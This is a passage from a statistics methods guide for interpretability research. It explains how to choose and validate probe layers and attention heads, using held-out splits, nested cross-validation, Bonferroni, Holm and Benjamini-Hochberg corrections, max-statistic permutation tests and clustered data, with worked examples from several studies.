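The groups also affect the error bars. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) computed its confidence intervals by resampling questions instead of individual answers, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If each of 100 questions has ten answers, and scores within a question correlate at 0.5, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 180 independent ones.

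### Matching the split to the claim

A split supports a claim about new data only if the held-out part is new in the way the claim describes. Holding out items tests whether a result extends to new items written from the same templates. A claim about new templates requires holding out whole templates, and a claim about other datasets requires testing on another dataset. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* grouped problems and also held out error types. It trained its probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each type, because a probe could otherwise succeed by learning the surface signs of each one.

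The selection set should also match the claim, or it may favour a layer that works only on familiar material. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared lie-detection probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer model. For two of the probes, its general validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5, which separated lies from honest answers weakly or not at all in most evaluations. The study then used role-play data to choose layers 22 and 36 for those probes, and reported results for both the early and later layers. Reporting both is right when a selection rule picks an odd layer, because replacing the rule is itself a choice made after seeing results. The later layers weren't always better. On one evaluation, layer 22 scored 0.862 and layer 4 scored 0.645, but on another, layer 22 scored 0.170 and layer 4 scored 0.520.

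Yen's results show the same problem after the leak is gone. With both versions of each passage kept together, the probe's average accuracy on NQ-Swap was 88% at layer 20 and 82% at layer 28. But Yen wanted to use the probe to detect when a model silently corrects a wrong year while splitting a biography into separate claims. On that task, the AUC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28, so choosing by accuracy on NQ-Swap would have picked the wrong layer. This evidence doesn't justify adopting layer 28 either, because Yen found it by looking at the results on the target task. After correction for 21 layers, layer 28 beat random directions under two ways of drawing those directions, but not under a third.

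### Nested cross-validation

With a few hundred examples, setting aside a third of them for a single evaluation is expensive. Nested cross-validation lets every example contribute to the final score without letting it influence the choice of layer used to score it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the general formulas. With five folds, the steps are:

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds, keeping related examples together.
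2. Put fold 1 aside and divide the other four into inner folds.
3. For each layer, train a probe on all but one of the inner folds and score it on the remaining one. Repeat until every inner fold has had its turn, then average the scores.
4. Choose the layer with the highest average, retrain its probe on all four outer folds, and score it once on fold 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for folds 2 to 5, choosing the layer anew each time, and average the scores over all examples.

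The final average excludes the scores from step 3, which are used only to choose a layer. The chosen layer may differ between folds, so the average estimates the score of the whole procedure of scanning and choosing. It applies to a particular layer only if the same layer is chosen in every fold.

*RobustModelMaker* (2026) measures the computation required as outer folds times inner folds times candidates. Five outer folds, four inner folds and 32 layers require 640 probes, plus five for the retraining. Nested cross-validation takes little compute for linear probes, since the researcher can save the activations once and reuse them. It takes even less for patching, where the inner loop only averages existing results. In the invented scan, the researcher could run it on the table of 6,400 successes and failures without patching anything again.

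Acharya and colleagues used a lighter version in their study of spelling knowledge. They divided the query words into three groups and, for each group, chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. If those averages come from ordinary three-fold probes, the layer choice for group 3 still depends partly on group 3, because the probe scored on group 1 was trained partly on group 3. But group 3's own scores play no part in the choice, so any remaining bias should be small. Their preliminary runs had two larger flaws. They tried every fourth layer, so deeper models had more candidates, which could have made scale appear to help. They also started each probe from the previous fold's solution, which had been trained on words now in the test fold. Fixing both flaws changed accuracy by −2.1 to +0.4 points, depending on the task.

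A nested analysis only checks the choices that its inner loop repeats. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used one to test whether choosing a layer and a number of dimensions had inflated its AUC. The AUC was 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 without on Qwen2-7B, and 0.788 with nesting and 0.761 without on GPT-2 Large. But the search it describes tries ten different numbers of dimensions and does not vary the layer, and the ordinary analysis used a fixed eight dimensions instead of the best-scoring number. The small differences are therefore little evidence about the effect of choosing a layer.

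### Layer 15 of 18 in a model of cells

Kendiukhov (2026) applied nested cross-validation to a scan of Geneformer's layers in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. Geneformer is a transformer that reads the activity of genes in a single cell, with genes in place of words. Researchers have treated strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov tested this on data from experiments that suppressed 280 genes in a human cell line. For each suppressed gene, he measured how well a given layer's attention identified the other genes whose activity changed, and compared this with how well a simple correlation between the genes' activity levels identified them.

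Layer 13 was chosen as the primary layer before anyone looked at the suppression data, because it had best recovered known regulatory links in an earlier analysis of 497 brain cells. Attention at that layer had no advantage over the correlation, with an AUC of 0.704 against 0.703 (p = 0.73).

The nested analysis tested whether any of the 18 layers did better. Layer 15 was selected in all five folds, and its held-out advantage over the correlation was 0.040 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.062). The p-value was 0.0009, or 0.017 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies it by 18. Attention did better than the correlation for only 161 of the 280 genes.

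Agreement across all five folds is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because any two of the training sets share three quarters of their data. If layer 15 led by chance in the full data, it would also lead in most of the training sets. The agreement shows that the choice doesn't depend on any one fifth of the genes, but layer 15 still might not win with 280 new genes.

When every fold chooses the same layer, the pooled held-out score equals that layer's score on all the data. This is why Kendiukhov's table of tests lists the same 0.040 and the same p-value for the nested and ordinary analyses. Nested cross-validation is still close to unbiased on average, because scores that are too low when folds disagree offset scores that are too high when they agree.

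Suppose two layers are equally good and have independent errors, and each half of the data is used to choose the layer scored on the other half. The two halves will choose the same layer 50% of the time by chance. That layer scored higher on both halves, so its held-out scores will be too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors of a half's score. The rest of the time, each half scores the layer that did worse on it, and the scores will be too low by the same average amount. The two held-out scores therefore tend to be high or low together, with a correlation of 0.32, so a test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. This is a good reason to rely on the corrected p-value of 0.017 in the single-cell study, even though a separate evaluation set would need no correction.

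Kendiukhov also chose a layer on half the genes and tested it on the other 140, which gave p = 0.017. The small advantage in this dataset is therefore probably real. Which layer is best is less certain, since another part of the paper names layer 14 for the same task. The advantage also didn't carry over to experiments that activated genes in the same cell line, where attention did worse than the correlation. In a different type of cell, attention was ahead at all the layers reported, but layer 6 scored higher (0.776) than layer 15 (0.748). Nested cross-validation could not have revealed these differences, because all its folds came from one experiment. The advantage also doesn't have much practical value, since ranking genes by how much their activity varies, without any model, scored 0.881.

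### Five heads out of 144

The same procedure works for attention heads, where there are more candidates. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) looked for the heads that GPT-2 Small relies on to copy a word. Each example listed four words and repeated the first three, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples and divided them in half before measuring any effect. On the first half, Huang switched off each of the 144 heads in turn, recorded how much the log-probability of the right word fell, and picked the five heads with the largest drops.

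On the other half, switching off one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. For random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029 nats, or 3%. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five, and neither did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974). Because the noise was so small compared to the real differences between heads, choosing and scoring on the same examples would probably have inflated the effect very little.

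The evidence that the heads are specific to copying was much weaker. Huang measured how much more the five heads affected copying than arithmetic, and found a difference of 0.139 nats, which random sets of heads equalled or exceeded 7.8% of the time. Most of the 0.412 nats was therefore not specific to copying. In a rerun with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. The drop in the difference is more informative than the rise in p, because more examples would not necessarily have lowered p even for a real effect. Results for random sets vary mainly because the sets contain different heads, and more data doesn't reduce that variation. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the same test did find specificity, with p = 0.001.

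Both halves used the same sentence pattern and the same pool of words, so the held-out result applies only to new combinations of those words. Huang also used a single split and didn't test whether another would have produced the same five heads. Held-out data also cannot reveal a faulty measurement, because the same code would repeat the error on both halves. Huang first audited existing code that was supposed to switch off one head but instead blanked part of the combined output of all the heads in a layer. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and none of its top five heads were among the correct five.

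With a larger model, it can help to narrow the search in stages. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) ranked the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B by how they attended in a copying task, tested only the top 32 by switching them off on new prompts, and selected eight of them. On 256 further prompts, switching off the eight together lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 3.454 logits, compared with 0.170 for matched heads from the same layers. The result covers only prompts that the model already answered correctly by a clear margin.

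### What splitting costs

Dividing the data makes both choosing the layer and scoring it noisier. In the invented scan, the standard error of layer 20's recovery rate is 3.3 points with all 200 text pairs and 4.6 points with half of them. The bias of the original estimate is at most about 2.8 points (see the previous section), so the biased estimate would usually be closer to the truth than the unbiased one. If all the competing layers are equally good and their errors are independent, an even split gives a smaller typical error only when there are at least six such layers. The argument for splitting is still strong, because selection bias always shifts the estimate in the same direction and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for it. But with few examples and few serious competitors, nested cross-validation or a correction to the estimate probably uses the data better.

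The selection and evaluation sets don't have to be the same size. When several layers have nearly the same true score, choosing the wrong one makes little difference, but a smaller evaluation set widens the final interval. A large evaluation set is therefore better when the main goal is to estimate the size of the effect, though a claim about which layer is best needs more selection data.

The number of examples can also be misleading when one outcome is rare. *PRISM* (2026), which studies unsafe actions by models that use software tools, trained probes on one set of scenarios, chose and froze a layer on another, and kept the final test untouched. Each model's selection set had 2,560 responses, but only two of the Qwen model's responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family of scenarios. The study chose layers by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe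 responses. If the two unsafe responses count equally, getting one of them right or wrong changes that score by 25 percentage points, so those two responses could easily determine which layer is chosen.

Any single split is also arbitrary, and another random seed may give a different layer and a different score. Trying several splits shows how much this matters, but reporting the best of them reintroduces selection bias. Suppose a researcher randomly divides the 200 text pairs in half ten times, and layer 20 scores highest on the selection half every time. Its score on the evaluation halves will vary around 31% with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so the best of the ten will average about 36%. This five-point excess is larger than the bias the researcher was trying to remove.

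A researcher can avoid this by fixing one split in advance, or by running many splits and reporting the average score together with how often each layer ranked first. The average is more stable than the score from any one split. Because all the splits reuse the same 200 text pairs, the spread of scores between them shows how much the result depends on the choice of split, and is not a confidence interval for new data.

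## Correcting p-values for the number of locations tried

A researcher who can't spare a separate evaluation set can search and test on the same examples, provided the p-value accounts for the search. The result supports a weaker claim than a held-out score does: that at least one of the locations has an effect. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, review the same problem in particle physics, where researchers scan a range of masses for signs of a new particle. They distinguish the local p-value, calculated as if only one mass had been tested, from the global p-value, the probability that chance would produce a signal at least as strong anywhere in the range. When the ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson, the local p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and the global one was about 100 times larger, which was still small enough to support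 the discovery. Layer scans rarely produce p-values that far below the significance threshold.

### Which tests belong to the family

A family should contain every test whose result could have become the reported finding. For a layer scan, that includes every combination of location, patch length and metric the researcher tried. Several models or tasks (cells) belong to one family if the researcher could have chosen the best result among them as the main finding. If the paper makes a separate claim about every cell, a reader can treat each cell as its own family, but should then expect about one false positive for every 20 cells that have no effect.

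*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) calculated how much such choices matter. It picked four attention heads in a Gemma model by switching heads off, then tested whether the same four also scored high on copying text. All four were in the top 38 of 192 heads, which would happen with probability 0.0013 if the scores were random. The study had specified the cut-off of 38 beforehand. Reporting the best result from three scores and three cut-offs would have raised the p-value to 0.0133, about ten times larger but still significant.

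No formal rule determines how widely to define the family of tests. Grosso and colleagues note that a student running one search, the head of a research programme and the director of a laboratory would each count the tests differently. Physicists conventionally correct for the search range of the published analysis, and the review recommends that they state that range, because readers can't judge a global p-value without it.

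A location fixed in advance counts as one test only if the researcher didn't choose it by looking at the same data. Suppose a researcher plots all 32 layers, notices a bump at layer 20 and runs a single significance test there. The p-value still needs correcting for 32 tests, even if the researcher wrote "layer 20" into a plan after seeing the plot, because they would have tested whichever layer had the bump. A layer taken from another dataset or an earlier publication counts as one test, as with layer 13 in Kendiukhov's study of single cells.

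### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

With 32 layers, the Bonferroni correction counts a layer as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. If no layer has an effect, each has at most a 0.05/32 chance of passing this threshold, so the chance that at least one passes is at most 32 × (0.05/32) = 0.05. This bound holds however strongly the layers are correlated, because the chance that at least one passes is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. The correction therefore controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive.

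Holm's method controls the same error rate but can accept more layers. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the procedure. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the layers declared significant. The researcher ranks the 32 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/32, and declares every layer up to that rank significant. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively correlated in a particular way. Here are the seven smallest p-values from an invented scan, with each method's thresholds; the other 25 are above 0.05.

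| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.00156 | 0.00161 | 0.00313 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.00156 | 0.00167 | 0.00469 |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.00156 | 0.00172 | 0.00625 |
| 5 | 0.0070 | 0.00156 | 0.00179 | 0.00781 |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.00156 | 0.00185 | 0.00938 |
| 7 | 0.0130 | 0.00156 | 0.00192 | 0.01094 |

Bonferroni accepts two layers, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg six. Holm never helps the top layer, because its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

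### Why a long list doesn't validate the top layer

With a false discovery rate of 5%, the share of false positives among the accepted layers averages at most 5% across studies. Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls this rate, would accept all 32 layers if each had a p-value of 0.04, even though the best layer's Bonferroni-corrected p-value would be 1. A long list of accepted layers also doesn't amount to many separate confirmations, because the layers can share the same error. If no layer had a real effect and all 32 had exactly the same error, all 32 would be false positives in 5% of studies and none would be in the rest. The false discovery rate would still be 5%, but 32 significant layers would be no better evidence than one.

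Each test on the list also compares a layer with chance, not with the other layers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) examined layer 39 of a language model alongside three comparison layers. Of the 96 heads measured in the four layers, 94 were significant after correction, so significance couldn't distinguish layer 39 from the others. The largest effect in layer 39 was 4.5 times the median effect in the other layers, but comparing a maximum with a median inflates the ratio for any layer. When the study shuffled the heads among the layers, a randomly chosen layer scored 3.46 on the same comparison. Comparing median with median gave a ratio of 1.90, and maximum with maximum only 1.16. The study gives no p-value for any of these ratios because a claim about a layer needs layers as its units of analysis, and with only four measured, a random layer would come first a quarter of the time.

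Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction when comparing where models direct their attention after a right and a wrong answer. The difference was significant at 15 to 39 layers per model, in models with 16 to 40 layers, so it was spread over much of the network. He also measured the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, chose the layer where its average was lowest, and ran an ordinary t-test there against the neutral value of 0.5. Because he chose that layer from the data, the p-value should be corrected for the number of layers. The correction would make no practical difference here. The measure lies between 0 and 1 and the lowest averages were 0.08 to 0.32, so with 300 independent queries the gap from 0.5 is at least six standard errors in every model.

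Benjamini-Hochberg is a good choice when the finding is the list of significant layers. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, had models list animals and tested at every second layer whether the signal of the next animal was weaker when the model was about to change category, for example from farm to sea animals. They found this difference from layer 8 upwards. Choosing one best layer requires even more care when probes reach 100% accuracy. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that the "best" layer is then an arbitrary choice among tied layers, so the effect of intervening there depends on how the software breaks ties.

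### The max-statistic permutation test

A permutation test can account for correlation between layers because it measures how large the best result gets when there is nothing to find. For a probe, the steps are:

1. Compute the score at every layer and record the largest, T.
2. Shuffle the labels, keeping related examples together.
3. Using these same shuffled labels at every layer, retrain the probes, recompute all the scores and record the largest.
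4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Call the number of repetitions B.
5. Count the repetitions whose largest score is at least T. The corrected p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B).

Adding the ones counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. Patching experiments may have no labels to shuffle, but the researcher can instead flip the sign of each example's effect at random. This is valid if positive and negative effects of the same size would be equally likely without a real effect.

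Step 3 preserves the correlation between layers' scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which looks for the most similar pair of layers in two models, shuffles the order of the examples in one model and uses the same shuffled order for all of that model's layers. If each layer were shuffled separately, the scores would vary independently, so the largest would usually be higher and the test would be about as strict as Bonferroni.

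The shuffling must also preserve unrelated features of the data. *One Mistake, Three Layers* shuffled labels only within each protein, because moving them between proteins would have changed the number of positive labels per protein and made the threshold too easy to pass. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* similarly swapped "true" and "false" only within matched pairs of statements.

Any other search must also be repeated for every shuffle. *GLOW* (2026), a method for brain images, groups voxels into regions to bring out an effect. It warns that reusing those regions on the shuffled data would unfairly favour the real data, which they were built to suit. The equivalent mistake in a layer scan is to tune the prompt or regularisation on the real labels and then keep those settings for every shuffle.

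*Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, describes a way to avoid retraining least-squares probes for every shuffle of the labels. A least-squares probe's predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that doesn't depend on them, so the researcher can compute that matrix once for each layer and split. After that, 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. Logistic-regression probes have to be refitted for each shuffle.

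The researcher can get a corrected p-value for any layer by comparing its score with the same list of shuffled maxima. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) and *GLOW* both note that the test controls false positives when no candidate has an effect. If some candidates do have effects, the test is guaranteed to control false positives among the rest only if those effects leave the null distribution of the rest unchanged. A significant maximum therefore safely indicates an effect somewhere, but conclusions about particular layers depend on this extra assumption.

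### What the correction leaves unchanged

Correcting a p-value does not shrink the reported effect, so the 31% at layer 20 would still be too high on average. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defends its weakest main result, an AUC of 0.686 on 423 cases, by showing that its p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ is far below a Bonferroni threshold for 49 layers. Luck alone cannot explain that score, but it could still have raised it by a few hundredths. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports both a p-value and a score for how far the observed maximum exceeds the noise threshold, because neither can replace the other.

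Correcting the test also doesn't fix a poor comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the problems in interpretability are more fundamental than multiple testing, which was the salmon study's oversight. A probe on an untrained network may easily beat a shuffled-label baseline, because the input text itself carries information about the label.

Researchers should put the corrected threshold on the plot. *Go Figure* (2025) notes that the salmon paper's well-known image shows the uncorrected result, while only the text reports that nothing survived correction, and that readers often miss this.

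### Clustered examples and the smallest possible p-value

A permutation test depends on identifying the independent units correctly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them, which reduced 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters in one set. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for how correlation within a cluster affects variance. If a cluster has n examples whose scores correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + ρ(n − 1) times what it would be if they were independent.

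Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix p-values that treat dependent observations as independent. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) tested many measures of conversations between people and language models and checked its findings on 50 conversations it had set aside. Of the findings that were significant after allowing for clustering, 57% replicated, compared with 30% of those that were significant only when the study pooled all the turns as if they were independent.

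The number of clusters also limits how small a p-value can get. With 12 clusters, the researcher averages the effect within each one and flips the signs of the 12 averages in every possible way, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/4,096 ≈ 0.00024, which occurs only when all 12 averages are positive. A Bonferroni correction raises this minimum to 0.0078 for 32 layers, which is still significant, but to 0.25 for 1,024 heads, so no head could reach significance, however large its effect.

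| Clusters | Sign combinations | Smallest one-sided p | Most tests it can survive under Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0039 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00098 | 51 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.00024 | 204 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.00003 | 1,638 |

The max-statistic test avoids the multiplication, so its smallest p-value is 1/4,096 no matter how many heads it covers. But a real effect still has to be very consistent in size across clusters to stand out, because if 1,024 heads have no effect and are independent, at least one will be positive in all 12 clusters about 22% of the time.

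More questions or repeated runs within the same clusters don't raise the limit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) computes a permutation p-value only if its selection and evaluation sets each contain at least eight different pairs, and copies of one pair don't count. Even with plenty of clusters, using few sign flips makes the possible p-values coarse and the test too conservative, according to *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026).

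The number of random comparisons also limits how small a p-value can be. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared its chosen layers with randomly placed windows of layers, using 30 windows for some models and 50 for others, so the smallest possible p-values were 1/31 ≈ 0.032 and 1/51 ≈ 0.020. None of the 221 comparisons (17 concepts in each of 13 models) could have survived a Bonferroni correction. The chosen layer beat the random windows in 169 of them, but the paper cautions against treating the 221 as independent because concepts within a model are correlated.

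### The best of 1,089 locations

Robbani scanned 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B and ran a max-statistic test on the 1,024 that were heads. For each of six types of group, he shuffled which group had which survey answers, recomputed every head's correlation and kept the highest, repeating this 2,000 times. The highest correlation on shuffled data averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type of group, and its 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.46.

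He also estimated the effect on held-out data in two ways. In one, he chose the head using three prompt templates and scored it on the fourth. In the other, he chose it using half the groups and scored it on the rest, over 200 random splits.

| Type of group | Groups | Best head, selected | Best head, held-out | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 18 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | < 0.0005 |
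| Education and income | 33 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | < 0.0005 |
| Religion and party | 30 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | < 0.0005 |
| Race and party | 28 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | < 0.0005 |
| Race and ideology | 30 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.0025 |
| Race and religion | 30 | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.0155 |

All six maxima exceed the noise. The tests left out a few groups with missing data, which raised the three maxima involving race by 0.02 to 0.04. The selected correlations run from 0.45 to 0.74 and the held-out ones from 0.21 to 0.63, so the inflation is substantial even where the p-value is tiny. A held-out correlation of 0.21 can still be meaningful even though noise can reach 0.34, because noise reaches that level only as the best of 1,024 heads, and a head that held no information would average about zero on new data.

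Each p-value is corrected for the heads tried within one type of group. If the six types are treated as one family of tests, race and religion fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/6 = 0.0083. It passes under Holm's method, because the other five types pass first and the last p-value then only has to be below 0.05. Race and religion is still the weakest case in other ways. No head came first in more than 22 of its 200 splits, while one head came first in 87 for religion and party.

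That head, number 16 in layer 11, is also the one Robbani tested as a fixed location across all six types. Its correlations were 0.33 to 0.67, and he reports p < 0.001 for each, surviving a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads. The second part can't follow from the test he describes. It used 1,000 shuffles, so no p-value could be below 1/1,001, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives more than 1. Surviving the correction would take about 20,500 shuffles. (A p-value recorded as zero, because no shuffle reached the observed value, would appear to survive any correction.)

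His max-statistic results offer a better check, because Robbani acknowledges that he first noticed this head when it kept appearing in the top ten for different types. The head fails for race and religion, where its correlation of 0.33 is below even the lowest of the 95th percentiles, 0.34. It passes for the other five types, where it scored at least 0.47, above the highest of those percentiles. Keeping the same head for every type prevents him from choosing a new one each time, but it doesn't correct for the original search. As an independent check, he points to a second model family in which a single head again works across most types. That is a different head in a different layer, so it supports the idea that such heads exist more than it supports the result for this one.

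### From 240 items to 12 pairs

Robbani then tested whether the model uses this information. For each type of group, he took 12 pairs of groups and 20 survey questions per pair, or 240 items. He replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer with those from the other group's prompt, and measured how far the model's predicted answers moved towards that group's real answers. He did this at every layer, compared each result with that of patching a randomly chosen layer, and calculated a t-statistic, the average difference divided by its standard error.

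| Type of group | By item: best layer | t | Corrected p | By pair: best layer | t | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 11 | 4.55 | 0.0005 | 11 | 3.22 | 0.066 |
| Race and religion | 1 | 4.10 | 0.0005 | 8 | 2.94 | 0.122 |
| Age and party | 15 | 3.31 | 0.015 | 14 | 2.37 | 0.266 |
| Religion and party | 8 | 2.94 | 0.036 | 8 | 2.58 | 0.210 |
| Education and income | 9 | 2.47 | 0.143 | 15 | 1.57 | 0.822 |
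| Race and party | 14 | 2.40 | 0.177 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.524 |

Both p-values come from max-statistic tests over the 32 layers. Treating the 240 items as independent gives significant results for four of the six types. Averaging within pairs leaves none significant and changes the best layer in four of the six. For race and ideology, t drops from 4.55 to 3.22, so treating the items as independent understated the variance of the average by a factor of two. With 20 questions per pair, the formula above shows that a correlation of only about 0.05 is enough to do this.

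The study's plot of this sweep is misleading on its own, because its bars and noise threshold treat the items as independent. The text and tables report the tests by pair. There may be fewer than 12 independent units if some pairs share a group or a question.

Education and income had the largest average shift in the study but the weakest corrected result, because the effect varied so much between pairs. This is a reason for the max-statistic test to compare layers by a t-statistic or another standardised score. If it compared raw effects, a few noisy layers could set the threshold for all the others.

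### One t-statistic, two p-values

For race and ideology, the t of 3.22 at layer 11 gives p = 0.0020 if the layer was fixed beforehand and p = 0.066 if it was chosen as the best of 32. Both p-values are one-sided and use all 4,096 sign combinations. Layer 11 reaches a t of at least 3.22 in 8 of these combinations, while at least one of the 32 layers does so in about 270. Both calculations are correct, so the conclusion depends on why Robbani tested layer 11.

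How the layer was chosen is less of a problem for this test than for the head's correlations. He chose layer 11 from the map of correlations, before any layer sweep, and patched it in three other types of group before trying groups defined by race and ideology. The patching results for race and ideology therefore had no influence on the choice. The map and the patching score depend on the same survey answers, so they aren't fully independent, but it's hard to see how sampling error in the survey would make a patch at layer 11 in particular look effective.

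Robbani tested layers 11 and 1 in all six types, so the family contains 12 tests even if the layer is treated as fixed. Multiplying the p-value by 12 gives 0.023, which is still significant. The result would survive a family of up to 25 tests, but not one that also included the 24 tests in his earlier patching experiment, some of which used the same layer. Patching layer 11 probably does move the model's answers for race and ideology, but the result doesn't show that layer 11 matters more than other layers. Robbani says that 12 pairs are too few to confirm that the best layer in a sweep beats the other 31. A preregistered replication would settle the question of when he chose the layer.

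The value of 0.066 is also strange. Plain Bonferroni gives 32 × 0.0020 = 0.064, or 0.0625 with the exact 8/4,096. The max-statistic test is supposed to be less strict than Bonferroni when layers are correlated, but here it is slightly stricter. Both tests are one-sided, so a one-sided versus two-sided difference can't explain the gap.

The likely reason is that a t of 3.22 is not equally rare at every layer. With only 12 values, the sign-flip distribution of t depends on how those values are spread. At layer 11, t reaches 3.22 in 0.20% of combinations, compared with about 0.41% for normally distributed data. If the other layers are closer to 0.41%, the chances for all 32 add up to about 0.13, twice the max-statistic result of 0.066. Correlation between layers would then have helped, but layer 11's t being more unusual than its size suggested would have cancelled out the benefit.

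Tracking the smallest p-value in each shuffle, instead of the largest t, removes this problem. This version of the test compares each layer with its own null distribution, and it can never give a larger p-value than Bonferroni. For race and ideology, the result would be at most 0.0625 and might fall below 0.05. But switching to this version after seeing 0.066 would be another data-dependent choice.

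### Is Bonferroni too strict for correlated layers?

The Bonferroni correction is often too strict when errors are correlated across layers. If the errors at 32 layers are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, a p-value threshold of about 0.013 per layer keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0016, which a real effect of moderate size could easily fail to meet. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* makes the same point about candidates scored on one shared dataset, and recommends a permutation test where the data allow it.

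Correlation between layers is a good reason to plan a max-statistic test, but it doesn't justify skipping correction. Researchers can't assume that a result that fails Bonferroni would pass a test that accounts for the correlation, as the sweep over layers for race and ideology shows. A result that passes Bonferroni needs no more elaborate correction. High correlation makes it easier to establish that an effect exists but no easier to say where it is, since neighbouring layers will usually show it too.

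### Does exploratory work need correction?

Some researchers argue that a scan only generates hypotheses, so a strict threshold would throw away promising leads. Grosso and colleagues partly agree. They separate screening, which picks out anomalies worth following up, from discovery, which needs a specific hypothesis and independent data. Researchers need a corrected p-value to state as a finding that the effect exists, but not to call layer 20 a candidate for the next experiment, provided they report the full curve and how many locations they tried.

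Grosso and colleagues recount a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that particle physicists produced at least 100,000 potential bumps in their histograms every year. Chance alone would make several of these four standard errors high, so he advised experimenters to treat any bump below about five standard errors as a reason to repeat the experiment. A program called GAME hid a physicist's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed his own.

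Robbani followed the same advice with layer 1. His first sweep covered three types of group, and layer 1 had the strongest result by item for race and religion. He noted that identity information might enter at this early point, then tested layer 1 in the three types he added later, where it counted as a fixed location. The one-sided p-values were 0.033, 0.12 and 0.77. None survives correction for even those three tests, and he leaves the idea as a hypothesis to test on another model.

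## Selecting a band of layers instead of a single layer

A band such as layers 19 to 21 is often easier to defend than a single layer, because the three layers may change order in a new sample and still score higher than the rest. But if a study uses the same data to choose the band's edges and to score the band, the score is too high for the same reason that the score of a single best layer is.

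Averaging over a band doesn't remove much noise either. If the errors of three neighbouring layers have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their average is only 3% smaller than that of a single layer, compared with 42% smaller if the errors were independent.

### Ways to draw the edges

Here are five rules applied to the invented scan of 200 text pairs, in which recovery peaked at 31% at layer 20. (This assumes that the layers missing from the earlier table all scored below 19%.)

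| Rule | Band | Band under another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed range of depth | 12–21 (middle third) | 17–24 (third quarter) |
| Peak and its neighbours | 19–21 (one on each side) | 18–22 (two on each side) |
| Close to the peak's score | 19–21 (within 5 points) | 18–22 (within 10 points) |
| Above a threshold | 19–21 (at least 25%) | 18–22 (at least 20%) |
| Longest run among the best layers | 18–21 (best four) | 17–22 (best six) |

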